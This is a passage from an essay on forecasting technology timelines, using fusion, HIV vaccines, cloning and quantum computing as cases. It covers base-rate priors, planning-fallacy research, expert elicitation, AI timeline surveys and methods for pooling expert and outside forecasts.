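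In August 2026 that was still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), published by Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The company expects its own machine, SPARC, to be the second. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that SPARC is about 80% complete and that experts disagree about how soon fusion could become commercial. Another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, but *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026) treats that promise sceptically.

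### The HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the text that McGinnis (1984), a health official, sent to colleagues. The government's *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984) also refers to clinical testing. Many people instead remember her as promising a vaccine within two years.

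According to *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*, the first human trial began in 1987, so Heckler's date for that step was about a year too early. She gave no date for a vaccine that worked, which is the step that has taken decades. The first large trial ran from 1998 to 2003 and found no protection. Yokoo reports that the experts in Japan's 1992 survey had expected a vaccine in 2003.

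Later attempts did little better. *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines* reports that one vaccine raised the risk of infection among some of the men who received it. The best result came from a trial of 16,402 people that began in Thailand in 2003. *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development* gives the vaccine's efficacy as 31.2%, with a 4% probability of a result this strong if the vaccine had no effect. An adapted version then failed in South Africa. In July 2026, de Miguel wrote in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no HIV vaccine had yet shown protective efficacy in large trials, which is true only if the Thai result is excluded.

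Researchers now understand the obstacle much better. The immune system tends to attack conspicuous parts of the virus that vary from strain to strain, so the antibodies work against few other strains (aidsmap, *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses*, 2026). Researchers now aim for antibodies that work against many strains. Pandey's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* reports that, after 14 years of research, a candidate vaccine produced such antibodies in about 44% of macaques.

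However, the next trial to test whether a vaccine prevents infection is probably at least five years away, according to Gray (2026) in *A Population-Based HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trial Design*. It would therefore start in 2031 or later. Gray describes a first trial to test the principle and a second to win a licence. If the first candidate to reach a large trial worked, the second trial followed the first at once, and each took four years, as most recent trials have, a vaccine could not arrive before about 2039, 55 years after Heckler's announcement.

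### Cloning, and a date that kept moving

Japan's experts made the opposite error about cloning. In a 1997 survey, their median forecast for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. They responded just before scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep they had already cloned from an udder cell.

Respondents to the first survey, in 1971, had been more accurate. They expected researchers to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and a team in Hawaii reported cloned mice in 1998. Expert opinion did not become steadily more accurate after that survey. In 1984 the biologists James McGrath and Davor Solter called the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer "biologically impossible". Yokoo suggests that a survey's median hides the views of a far-sighted minority. Breakthroughs often start with such a minority, because only one team has to succeed.

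In five surveys from 1977 to 2009, experts always expected a treatment that prevents cancer from spreading to be 14 to 21 years away. In the 1977 survey, they expected one in 1993. The next three surveys listed here asked the question in two fields, and the expected dates were 1999 and 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the 2009 survey, experts expected researchers to develop such a drug by 2023.

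Experts can rationally predict the same remaining wait year after year. If they knew that a goal had a fixed 4% chance of success each year, their median estimate of the remaining wait would always be about 17 years. But nobody knows the yearly chance for a hard goal, and each year without success is evidence that it is lower than people thought. The expected remaining wait should therefore grow with each such year, unless progress on the problem offsets that evidence.

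### Quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Many physicists doubted that anyone could build one, because its basic units, called qubits, make errors so easily. Shor published the first method of correcting those errors in 1995. By 1997 several groups had proved that a machine can correct errors faster than they build up if each operation fails rarely enough, which gave experts a known route to building one.

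It took 27 years to demonstrate convincingly that spreading stored information over more qubits could make errors rarer, a central step. Google's researchers did so in 2024 on a chip with 105 qubits. The estimated number of qubits needed to break a common form of encryption has also fallen, from 20 million in a 2019 estimate to fewer than a million in a 2025 estimate by Google's Craig Gidney. By late 2026 nobody had announced a machine that could break it.

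The mathematician Michele Mosca gave one of the few early forecasts with probabilities. In 2015 he estimated a one in seven chance that someone would break this encryption with a quantum computer by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. Since he thought it much more likely that no one would do so by 2026, we can learn little about his judgement from the fact that no one did.

### What separates short waits from long ones

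Knowing a route to a goal helps people reach it sooner, but the size of the steps matters too. Frisch and Peierls could name an explosive for an atomic bomb, a way of producing it and a way of setting it off, while Bhabha could say only that somebody would find a method of controlling fusion. Quantum engineers have had a route to a large-scale quantum computer since the 1990s but have not yet built one, because one step requires them to multiply the number of good qubits by thousands.

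The number of unsolved steps has a surprisingly strong effect on near dates. Suppose that each step takes eight years on average, with a constant hazard rate, and that each can start only when the one before it is finished. This is the chance of finishing within ten years:

| Unsolved steps | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 1% |

Five such steps take 40 years on average, and the chance of completing them all within ten years is 1%. A forecaster who used a single constant hazard rate with the same average would put that chance at 22%. G(t) should therefore start close to zero when several steps must follow one another.

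Fast feedback makes each step shorter. A vaccine trial needs thousands of volunteers and several years to show whether a design works. The MAUD Committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle of the bomb on a small scale, but physicists could measure in the laboratory how uranium nuclei behaved and calculate the rest. Vaccine researchers lack an equally trustworthy measurement. Gray's proposed trial is meant partly to provide one, by checking whether a certain level of antibodies in the blood predicts protection.

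Money helps most when people know what to spend it on. Fusion has recently begun to attract large private investments. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Large sums can pay for SPARC, the company's demonstration fusion machine, because its builders have a design. No comparable sum would have bought an HIV vaccine in 1990, because researchers didn't know which immune response would protect people.

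A single demonstration is far easier to achieve than wide use. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, yet her birth proved that cloning from body cells was possible. A vaccine that protects 31% of people succeeds far more often, but still isn't good enough to license. Competing products can also raise the standard. Gray notes that highly effective drugs for preventing HIV have made it harder to design an ethical and informative HIV vaccine trial.

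Five cases can't show which of these factors matters most. The bomb project had nearly all the advantages at once, and the war supplied both the money and the urgency.

### Famous cases and unfinished waits

People tell these stories because the wait was unusually short or long, or because the experts were badly wrong. A goal that experts expected in 15 years and engineers reached in 17 gets less attention. The five cases therefore show how widely waits can vary, but they are a poor basis for estimating G(t).

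Lists of achievements have a different bias, because they leave out fields that failed. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on forecasting advanced AI lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median wait of 75 years. Davidson warns of this selection bias and allows for it when estimating the chance of success.

Leaving out unfinished waits makes the typical wait look too short. In the table of five cases, the two finished waits lasted 5 and 26 years, an average of about 16. The other three have lasted 29, 42 and 71 years so far, so the median of all five is at least 29 years.

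This problem is worst for recent goals. A goal that researchers first pursued in 2015 can appear in a list of achieved goals only if they reached it within 11 years. A forecaster who collects recent successes will therefore find that technology arrives quickly, even if most goals of the same age remain unreached. It is better to select goals by when people started pursuing them, and then track every one, whether or not it has been reached.

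### Slippage by readiness level

Engineering projects provide a less dramatic but more systematic sample. NASA grades the maturity of a technology on nine technology readiness levels, from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked on a mission. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual lengths of 28 NASA programmes that started at levels 4 to 8. They measured slippage as the extra time divided by the original estimate:

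| Level at the start | What already works | Average slippage | Worst case on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components in the laboratory | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | Components in realistic conditions | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | A prototype in realistic conditions | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | A prototype in space | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | The finished system in its tests | 7% | 21% |

On these averages, a ten-year plan takes almost 18 years if it starts at level 4 and less than 11 if it starts at level 8. The MAUD Committee's estimate fits this pattern. The committee's scientists had taken the work nearly as far as they could in the laboratory, which is roughly level 4, and the bomb took about 60% longer than planned. This single case is weak support, especially since part of the delay was spent waiting for approval.

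Even at level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time, so forecasters should widen the range of dates as well as move the middle later. Dubos and colleagues calculate that a programme starting at level 6 needs a margin of 43% to have an 80% chance of finishing within it. This assumes that slippage follows a normal distribution, but the sample of 28 programmes, with only about six at each level, was too small to establish that. Conrow (2011) later examined several of their claims, including those about probability distributions, in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*.

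The figures probably understate the risk for a typical distant goal. They leave out cancelled programmes, because the researchers needed a final duration to calculate slippage. And none of the programmes started below level 4, while many of the goals in feasibility debates are still below it. Dubos and colleagues quote the US Government Accountability Office as saying there is "no way to estimate how long" a satellite will take while its critical technologies are at an early stage of discovery. For goals like these, a forecaster needs a method that doesn't depend on a project plan.

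### Building G(t) from a base rate

Davidson's method, which he calls a semi-informative prior, adapts Laplace's rule of succession. Davidson replaces the rule's 50% chance of success in the first year with a chance of 1/N, where the forecaster chooses N from comparable goals. If people reached a share q of those goals within t years, then in the simplest version:

N = 1 + t(1 − q)/q

Davidson's optimistic estimate assumes that serious scientific fields develop half of the ambitious technologies they pursue within 50 years. N is then 51, and the chance of success in the first year is about 1/50. His conservative estimate assumes that they develop a quarter within 100 years, which makes the first-year chance about 1/300.

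Each year of failure then lowers the chance of success in the following year. After n years of failure, that chance is 1/(N + n). If N is 50, it is 1/50 at the start and 1/100 after 50 years of failure.

The forecaster gets the chance for a longer period by multiplying the yearly chances of failure. After 50 failed years, the chance of ten more is 99/100 × 100/101 × … × 108/109. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 99/109, or 91%. The next ten years therefore get a 9% chance of success. In general:

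chance of success within t more years = t/(N − 1 + n + t)

This formula assumes that success will come eventually, so it gives a version of G(t) that starts today. To forecast a date, the forecaster must multiply it by p, the probability of eventual success, which falls with each failure. If p was 0.6 at the start, it falls to 0.43 after 50 years without success, and the ten-year probability becomes 0.43 × 9%, or about 4%.

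The answer also depends on how confident the forecaster is in the first-year chance. Davidson represents this confidence with a number v, called virtual successes. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n/v), so failures change the forecast more slowly when v is higher. If N is 50 and the goal has gone unachieved for 50 years, the ten-year chance is 6% for v = 0.5, 9% for v = 1 and 12% for v = 2. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 because the goals he considered vary so much in difficulty.

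One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argues that the method is useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. A forecaster can partly answer this objection by choosing N to match the chance of success over the first few decades, so that it hardly matters whether each trial lasts a month or a year. But the forecaster still has to decide when attempts began.

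The assumption that every year has the same unknown chance of success is also wrong for a goal with many steps. Davidson compared his method with one that models the steps in sequence, which gave much lower chances in the early years. After a few decades the methods agreed to within a factor of two, because by then a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that only one may be left.

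### When to restart the clock

Suppose that researchers found a new route five years ago, and that the 45 years of failure before it reveal nothing about whether it will work. The forecaster can then count only five failures. The chance of ten more is 54/55 × 55/56 × … × 63/64 = 54/64, or 84%, so the next ten years get 16% instead of 9%. How much a restart matters depends on the first-year chance:

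| First-year chance | No failures counted | 5 years counted | 20 years counted | 50 years counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 16.9% | 15.6% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

If a goal looked very hard from the start, decades of failure are no surprise, and ignoring them changes little.

A restart is legitimate if the old failures would have been just as likely whether or not the new route was going to succeed. Atomic energy in 1940 meets this condition. Physicists had failed for years to get useful energy from atoms, but those failures came before anyone discovered that uranium nuclei split, so they were not evidence about a uranium chain reaction.

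Fusion is a harder case. SPARC depends on powerful magnets made from a new kind of superconductor, and its builders tested a full-size one in 2021. If we assume a 1/50 chance of success in the first year, fusion electricity has about an 8% chance of arriving in the next ten years when we count failures from 1955, and 16% when we count from 2021. The magnets allow a smaller and cheaper machine, which removes one cause of the long wait. But a power station will still have to breed its own fuel and survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and better magnets solve neither problem. A reasonable compromise is to count each year before 2021 as a quarter of a year, which gives about 12%.

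A first-year chance of 1/50 gives the HIV vaccine about a 10% chance of success in the next ten years if we count from 1984, and 14% if we count only the 14 years of work on the current approach. Neither figure is credible, because the trials alone would take until about 2039. Davidson acknowledges that the method ignores evidence about how close people are to the goal, which can make its near-term forecasts too high. If experts know how long the necessary steps take, forecasters should use that to set an earliest date.

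The history of the vaccine also shows how restarting the clock can mislead a forecaster. Researchers have tried proteins that trigger antibodies, then modified viruses meant to stimulate other immune cells, then combinations of the two, and then vaccines built from several strains. Each could have seemed like a new route. A forecaster who restarted the clock each time would still put the chance of success in the next ten years at about 16%, ignoring four decades of failure. The useful base rate in such a field is how often a promising new route has led to success.

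A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance what kind of discovery would justify a restart. If N comes from waits measured from the first attempt, it doesn't describe waits measured from a later breakthrough. The forecaster should therefore measure the waits for the comparison goals from similar breakthroughs, including ones that never led to success.

Sceptics can abuse the starting date too, by moving it back. People have wanted machines to do their work since ancient times, so someone could count failures to build a human-level AI from 5000 BC. Davidson found that starting then, with a first-year chance of 1/50, cut the chance of success by 2036 from 12% to 0.23%. But research was far slower in the ancient world. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 were equivalent to only 139 to 220 modern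 years.

Ignoring every past failure because there is a new route raises a forecast by only a limited amount. Even then, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/50, the chance of success within the next ten years is 17%. To justify a much higher figure, a forecaster has to argue that the new route is easier than a typical ambitious goal, by naming the remaining steps and estimating how long each will take.

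## Correcting the dates experts give and combining them with an outside forecast

Records of how long comparable goals took give an outside forecaster a starting point for G(t). The experts working on the goal usually have their own date, which may be very different. Suppose engineers give a goal a 50% chance of success within ten years, while the forecaster estimates 15% from the records. The forecaster then has to decide how far to move towards the engineers' figure.

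The engineers' date is weaker evidence than their judgement that the goal is feasible, because the date also depends on things they may know little about, such as funding, regulation and how quickly customers will buy.

### Planning from the steps in view

People tend to expect a task to go to plan even when they know that most of their earlier tasks ran late. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Their explanation, according to *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, is that people concentrate on the details of the current task and ignore what they know about how long similar tasks took.

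Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on Canadian university students. They asked 37 students when they would submit their honours theses, and compared the answers with the dates of submission. Later experiments covered shorter tasks:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Actual ÷ predicted | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
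| Coursework | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Coursework, with the deadline stated first | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

The averages understate how long the students took, because they leave out work that was still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking. Four of the 37 theses had not arrived two semesters later. The students were also too confident. On average, they were 74% certain of finishing the coursework in the second row on time, but they finished only 37% of it on time. Fewer than half of the thesis students finished even by the date they had predicted for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

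To see why, the researchers had students think aloud while they chose a date. Plans and expected progress made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3% and past experience 7%. Asking students to recall earlier assignments didn't remove the bias, which disappeared only when they also had to describe how the present assignment might take as long as their assignments usually did.

However, removing the bias did not make the predictions more accurate. Students who had done that exercise missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students who had not. The exercise only spread their errors in both directions instead of mostly one. Similarly, a forecaster who adds a well-chosen standard delay to every expert's date can expect the dates to be right on average, but any one of them may be as far off as before.

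Other students overestimated how long someone else would take to finish the computer assignment. They predicted an average of 8.5 days, while the students doing it predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. These outsiders paid more attention to past performance, which can mislead when the current case is different. Here, the students worked faster than they said they usually did.

The correlation between students' predicted and actual thesis times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. If the same is true of engineers, they may be better at saying which of two goals will come first, or which step will take longest, than at naming a year. A forecaster can use their judgement to order the goals or steps, and use records to estimate how long each will take.

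It is unclear how far these experiments apply to a goal decades away. Psychologists still disagree about the effect itself. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* describes a rival explanation, that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were, and *Self-regulation of time* reports disagreement over whether people mostly underestimate or overestimate. The tasks in the experiments also took days or weeks, and one person controlled each of them. In one experiment, the deadline was a much better guide to when students finished than their own predictions were, but most distant technical goals have no deadline.

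### What the expert's date leaves out

In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021), nine orthopaedic surgeons estimated the length of 759 operations over three months. They showed no significant bias in estimating their own operating time, but they underestimated the patient's total time in the room, including the time before and after surgery, by 17.3%.

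An engineer's date for a new reactor is likely to have the same fault on a larger scale, and sometimes the person asking the question introduces it. Much of the evidence on long-range expert forecasts comes from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask experts a structured set of questions to get ranges or probabilities. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which researchers told nuclear experts to assume a favourable regulatory environment. It also discusses 13 elicitations on how research funding would affect energy costs, none of which considered the effect of building and selling more of the technology. The answers are therefore conditional, like the Mars plans of 1969.

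Experts' ranges also tend to be too narrow. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which compares 16 elicitations of 169 energy experts, calls overconfidence "a persistent problem". A forecaster who knows how often past ranges contained the truth can correct for this by widening new ones. Suppose that experts' 90% ranges contained the outcome only half the time, and that their errors followed a bell curve. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 50% range only 0.674, so the ranges should have been about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674). An expert's range of 7 to 13 years would become roughly 3 to 17. The correction makes both very early and very late dates more probable.

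The choice of expert matters too. According to *Past speculations of the future*, the economist Gunther Tichy found in Delphi surveys from Germany and Austria in the 1990s that experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who claimed a little less knowledge. This fits the earlier point that believers select themselves into a field.

### Energy costs, where experts were too pessimistic

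In energy, adding some years to whatever date an expert gives would usually have made the forecasts worse, even though the discussion above seems to support doing so.

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with the actual costs. Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple models that extended past trends. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers, the middle forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer to it.

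Errors in forecasting costs lead to errors in forecasting dates. If a technology becomes competitive once its cost has halved, a forecaster who expects costs to fall by 10% a year will expect this to take 6.6 years. If costs instead fall by 20% a year, it will take 3.1 years. Adding a few years to correct for the planning fallacy would then make the forecast less accurate.

The researchers warn against generalising, with reason. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the six technologies are related and were all measured against a single year, so a few policies that favoured clean energy could have made all the forecasts too high at once. (The effect has lasted, though. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.)

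Gambhir and colleagues compared forecasts from expert elicitation, engineering assessment and past trends with what happened in the 2010s. Offshore wind costs fell faster, and nuclear costs rose faster, than forecast by any of the three methods. In both cases, much of the error came from factors outside the technology. Wind developers had to compete in auctions for contracts, which pushed prices down and encouraged larger turbines. Nuclear builders had few standard designs, and their projects were so large that they tended to overrun.

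In the elicitation on wind, people who claimed expertise in markets or costs were more optimistic than people who knew the turbines and their parts, and the optimists proved more accurate. The engineers may have known less about what would lower the price. Reputation probably also plays a part. Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. Quartz also reported that adoption had lagged because of politics and resistance from established companies, even as costs fell faster than forecast. An expert can therefore be too pessimistic about a technology's price and too optimistic about its spread.

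The correction to experts' dates should depend on the kind of goal. Gambhir and colleagues cite several studies that found costs fall faster for technologies made in large numbers of small, standard units. Experts' dates for goals that rely on these technologies may well be too late. For a one-off project on the scale of a nuclear plant, a delay like those in NASA's programmes is the better guess.

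### Dates for human-level AI

AI has an unusually long record of dated predictions. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 of them, most made long before the recent advances, and the most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. They found no support for the joke that forecasters always place it just before their own deaths. Their best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

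It rested on a mistake in reading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data had no column recording who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how the prediction was justified, and marked those that relied on "expert authority" instead of an argument. The same person could appear on both sides. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, each counted as an expert in one entry and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

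| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although each is small. People trying to build general AI expected it soonest, which again fits the point about selection. Armstrong's other finding held up better, since every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

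The dates experts give also depend on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most gave dates for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Any machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later. But the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that they could be built to do every occupation within 122 years.

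Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce the 77-year gap. But the gap is larger than any difference the survey found between kinds of researcher. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to master all tasks in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 10% point by fewer years, but still more than doubled it, from 9 years to 20.

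The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others gave its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both forms should give points on the same probability curve, but the resulting curves differed for every prediction in the survey. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

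Both main questions were about what machines would be able to do, not when employers would use them. A forecaster who wants to predict when jobs will disappear therefore needs to add the time adoption takes to the researchers' dates. The milestones reached since 2022 can help settle the separate question of whether the researchers expected AI too late or too early.

### Four ways to combine the two forecasts

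The simplest way to pool the engineers' 50% and the forecaster's 15% is to average the probabilities, which gives 32.5%. Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' answers this way.

A second method averages the log-odds, which means taking the geometric mean of the odds. The engineers' odds are 1 and the forecaster's are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. The square root of 1 × 0.176 is 0.42, which converts to a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 30%.

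Experts can be weighted by their performance on a test instead of equally. In risk analyst Roger Cooke's version, each expert gives ranges for a set of quantities whose true values the organisers know or soon will. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about two of the true values should fall outside them. A well-calibrated expert would have eight or more fall outside only about once in 2,400 tests, so an expert who does that badly gets a weight close to zero. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight. *The Social Cost of Carbon* describes how the research institute RFF scored ten experts and combined their forecasts of economic growth. If our forecaster earned three times the engineers' weight on such a test, the weighted average would be 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 15%, or about 24%.

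The fourth method splits the forecast, taking p from the experts and G(t) from records. Suppose the forecaster's 15% came from p = 0.6 and G(10) = 0.25. The engineers put p at 0.9, and the forecaster accepts this after looking into their reasons. Accepting it amounts to giving their claim a likelihood ratio of 6. The ten-year probability is then 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%.

The methods differ in how much they trust the engineers about timing. If p is 0.9, the engineers' 50% implies a G(10) of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Any answer between 22.5% and 50% is then the same as mixing their G(10) with the 0.25 from records:

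| Method | Ten-year probability | Weight on the engineers' G(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 22.5% | 0% |
| Average weighted 3 to 1 for the forecaster | 24% | 5% |
| Average of log-odds | 30% | 26% |
| Plain average | 32.5% | 36% |
| Engineers alone | 50% | 100% |

A forecaster who accepts the engineers' p and then takes a plain average therefore also lets them supply over a third of the waiting time. That might be reasonable, but the forecaster should choose it deliberately.

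### When each method is right

A plain average works when either the experts or the outside forecast is right and the forecaster can't tell which. For example, the engineers may have a new approach that would make the old records irrelevant if it is as good as they think. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that it is, the combined probability is half of the engineers' 50% plus half of the 15% based on the records, or 32.5%.

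Averaging log-odds makes more sense when both sides have seen much the same evidence and have weighed it with some random error. It also gives the same answer whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose news arrives that is three times as likely if the goal will be reached within ten years as if it won't. Averaging log-odds gives 56% in either order, while averaging the probabilities gives 55% if the forecaster updates first and 59% if they average first.

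The drawback of averaging log-odds is that extreme forecasts strongly affect the result. If one adviser gives 50% and another 1%, the plain average is 25.5% but the log-odds average is 9%. If any adviser gives 0%, the result is 0%, whatever the others think. The same applies to p, so if a single enthusiast gives "never" no probability, the group's forecast gives it none either. This makes it a poor method for a group that includes people who use 0% and 100% carelessly.

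Both kinds of average move too little from the starting forecast when advisers hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two advisers start at 10%, and each moves to 30% after learning something the other doesn't know. Either average leaves the group at 30%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 3.86, so together they justify 62%. Statisticians allow for this by extremising, which means pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1.

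I would hesitate to extremise forecasts of dates. Engineers in one field share most of their evidence, as the correlations between experts suggest, so the pooled forecast may have little excess caution to correct. Extremising also narrows the range of dates, and experts' ranges are usually too narrow already. With a multiplier of 1.5, the pooled 30% would drop to 21%, while a forecast of 60% for a later date would rise to 65%.

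Performance weights are attractive because they are based on evidence about the individual experts. But the test questions need to resemble the real one, and nobody can wait ten years to score a ten-year forecast. Predicting next year's test results well doesn't show that an engineer can forecast ten years ahead. Weights based on short-range questions are still better than weights based on reputation, as long as the forecaster doesn't rely too heavily on them over longer periods.

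The split is right when the experts' advantage lies in knowing whether the thing can work, and the records cover goals of a similar kind. Some evidence supports it. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the cost records of 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier ones. The best was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A new technology has no such record to extend, so in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) used the records of technologies with similar features to estimate how fast costs would fall. They asked experts only about things they knew, namely how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be adapted to its site. When they checked the method against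 wind power and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs, though wide ranges overlap easily and three technologies are not many.

The split fails when the experts know something about how near the goal is. If the engineers' 50% reflects a prototype that passed its tests last month, then G(10) should rise as well as p, and a forecaster who keeps it at 0.25 ignores the best evidence available. The split therefore works best as a starting point. The forecaster begins at 22.5% and asks the engineers what they have seen that would surprise them if the goal were 30 years away. The forecaster has reason to move towards the engineers' date if they can give a good answer, but not if they only express general confidence.

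### Generalist forecasters and domain experts

Some people would ask a good general forecaster instead of the engineers. This idea draws heavily on the work of Philip Tetlock, who found that the political experts he studied forecast no better inside their speciality than outside it. Tetlock later helped to run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency and called the best 2% superforecasters. A claim then spread that superforecasters had beaten professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%.

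A review by the research consultancy Arb, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups, and that the 30% claim was wrong. The figure came from comparing the analysts' prediction market with the project's most successful formula for combining its volunteers' forecasts, and most of those volunteers were not superforecasters. The formula took recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and extremised the result. The project's researchers chose it afterwards from about 20 candidates, although they said that several others did nearly as well.

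Without that formula the advantage disappeared. A prediction market made up of volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. How the forecasts were combined seems to have mattered at least as much as who made them. The comparison with experts is also doubtful, because the analysts chose their own questions. As one reader of the review pointed out, they may have forecast outside their expertise, such as a specialist on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble.

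Forecasters and health professionals performed about equally in the study the reviewers thought best. An unpublished extension of another study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, put the forecasters about 3% ahead. The reviewers suspected that in a technical field such as machine learning, experts who took up forecasting might do better than generalists, though they gave this only a 40% probability. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied that the best results come from using both. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* accepts that generalists can outperform experts, but says nobody yet knows by how much or in which fields.

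Most of this evidence concerns politics, health and other questions that are resolved within months or a few years. It gives no reason to think that a generalist can judge a heat shield better than the person who designed it. But it supports deferring to engineers much more about the steps than about the overall probability.

### Updating little and often

Gambhir and colleagues list the habits that Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner associate with good forecasting. These include breaking a problem into parts, looking for arguments against one's first answer, and reacting to new evidence quickly but only as much as it deserves. The list can't prove that the habits make people accurate, since careful people may tend both to have these habits and to be accurate. But there is also a mathematical reason to make only small changes to a forecast while waiting for an event.

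Assuming a constant hazard rate, the 22.5% chance of success by the original date falls to 20.5% after a year with no success and no other news, and to 12% after five such years. A forecaster should therefore cut the figure by less than a fifth of a percentage point after a month without news, but one who leaves it unchanged for five years will have a figure almost twice as high as it should be. The chance of success within the *next* ten years falls only from 22.5% to 22.2% after five years. People who don't say which of the two they are forecasting can easily think their forecast is up to date when it isn't.

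Most announcements should also change the forecast only slightly, because the forecaster expected them. Large changes are right when something happens that the forecaster thought improbable. An unexpected success in a full-size test may justify moving the forecast by 20 percentage points in a day, and a forecaster who always moves in small steps will update too slowly.

### Passing the forecast back and forth

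Pooling formulas use each forecast as given. In 2021, Savage and colleagues proposed improving the forecasts before pooling them, by passing them between two kinds of expert. Technical experts forecast how the technology will develop. Experts in public policy and technology adoption then consider what that forecast leaves out, such as a subsidy that might end or a rule that might change. The technical experts revise their forecast in response, and the exchange can be repeated.

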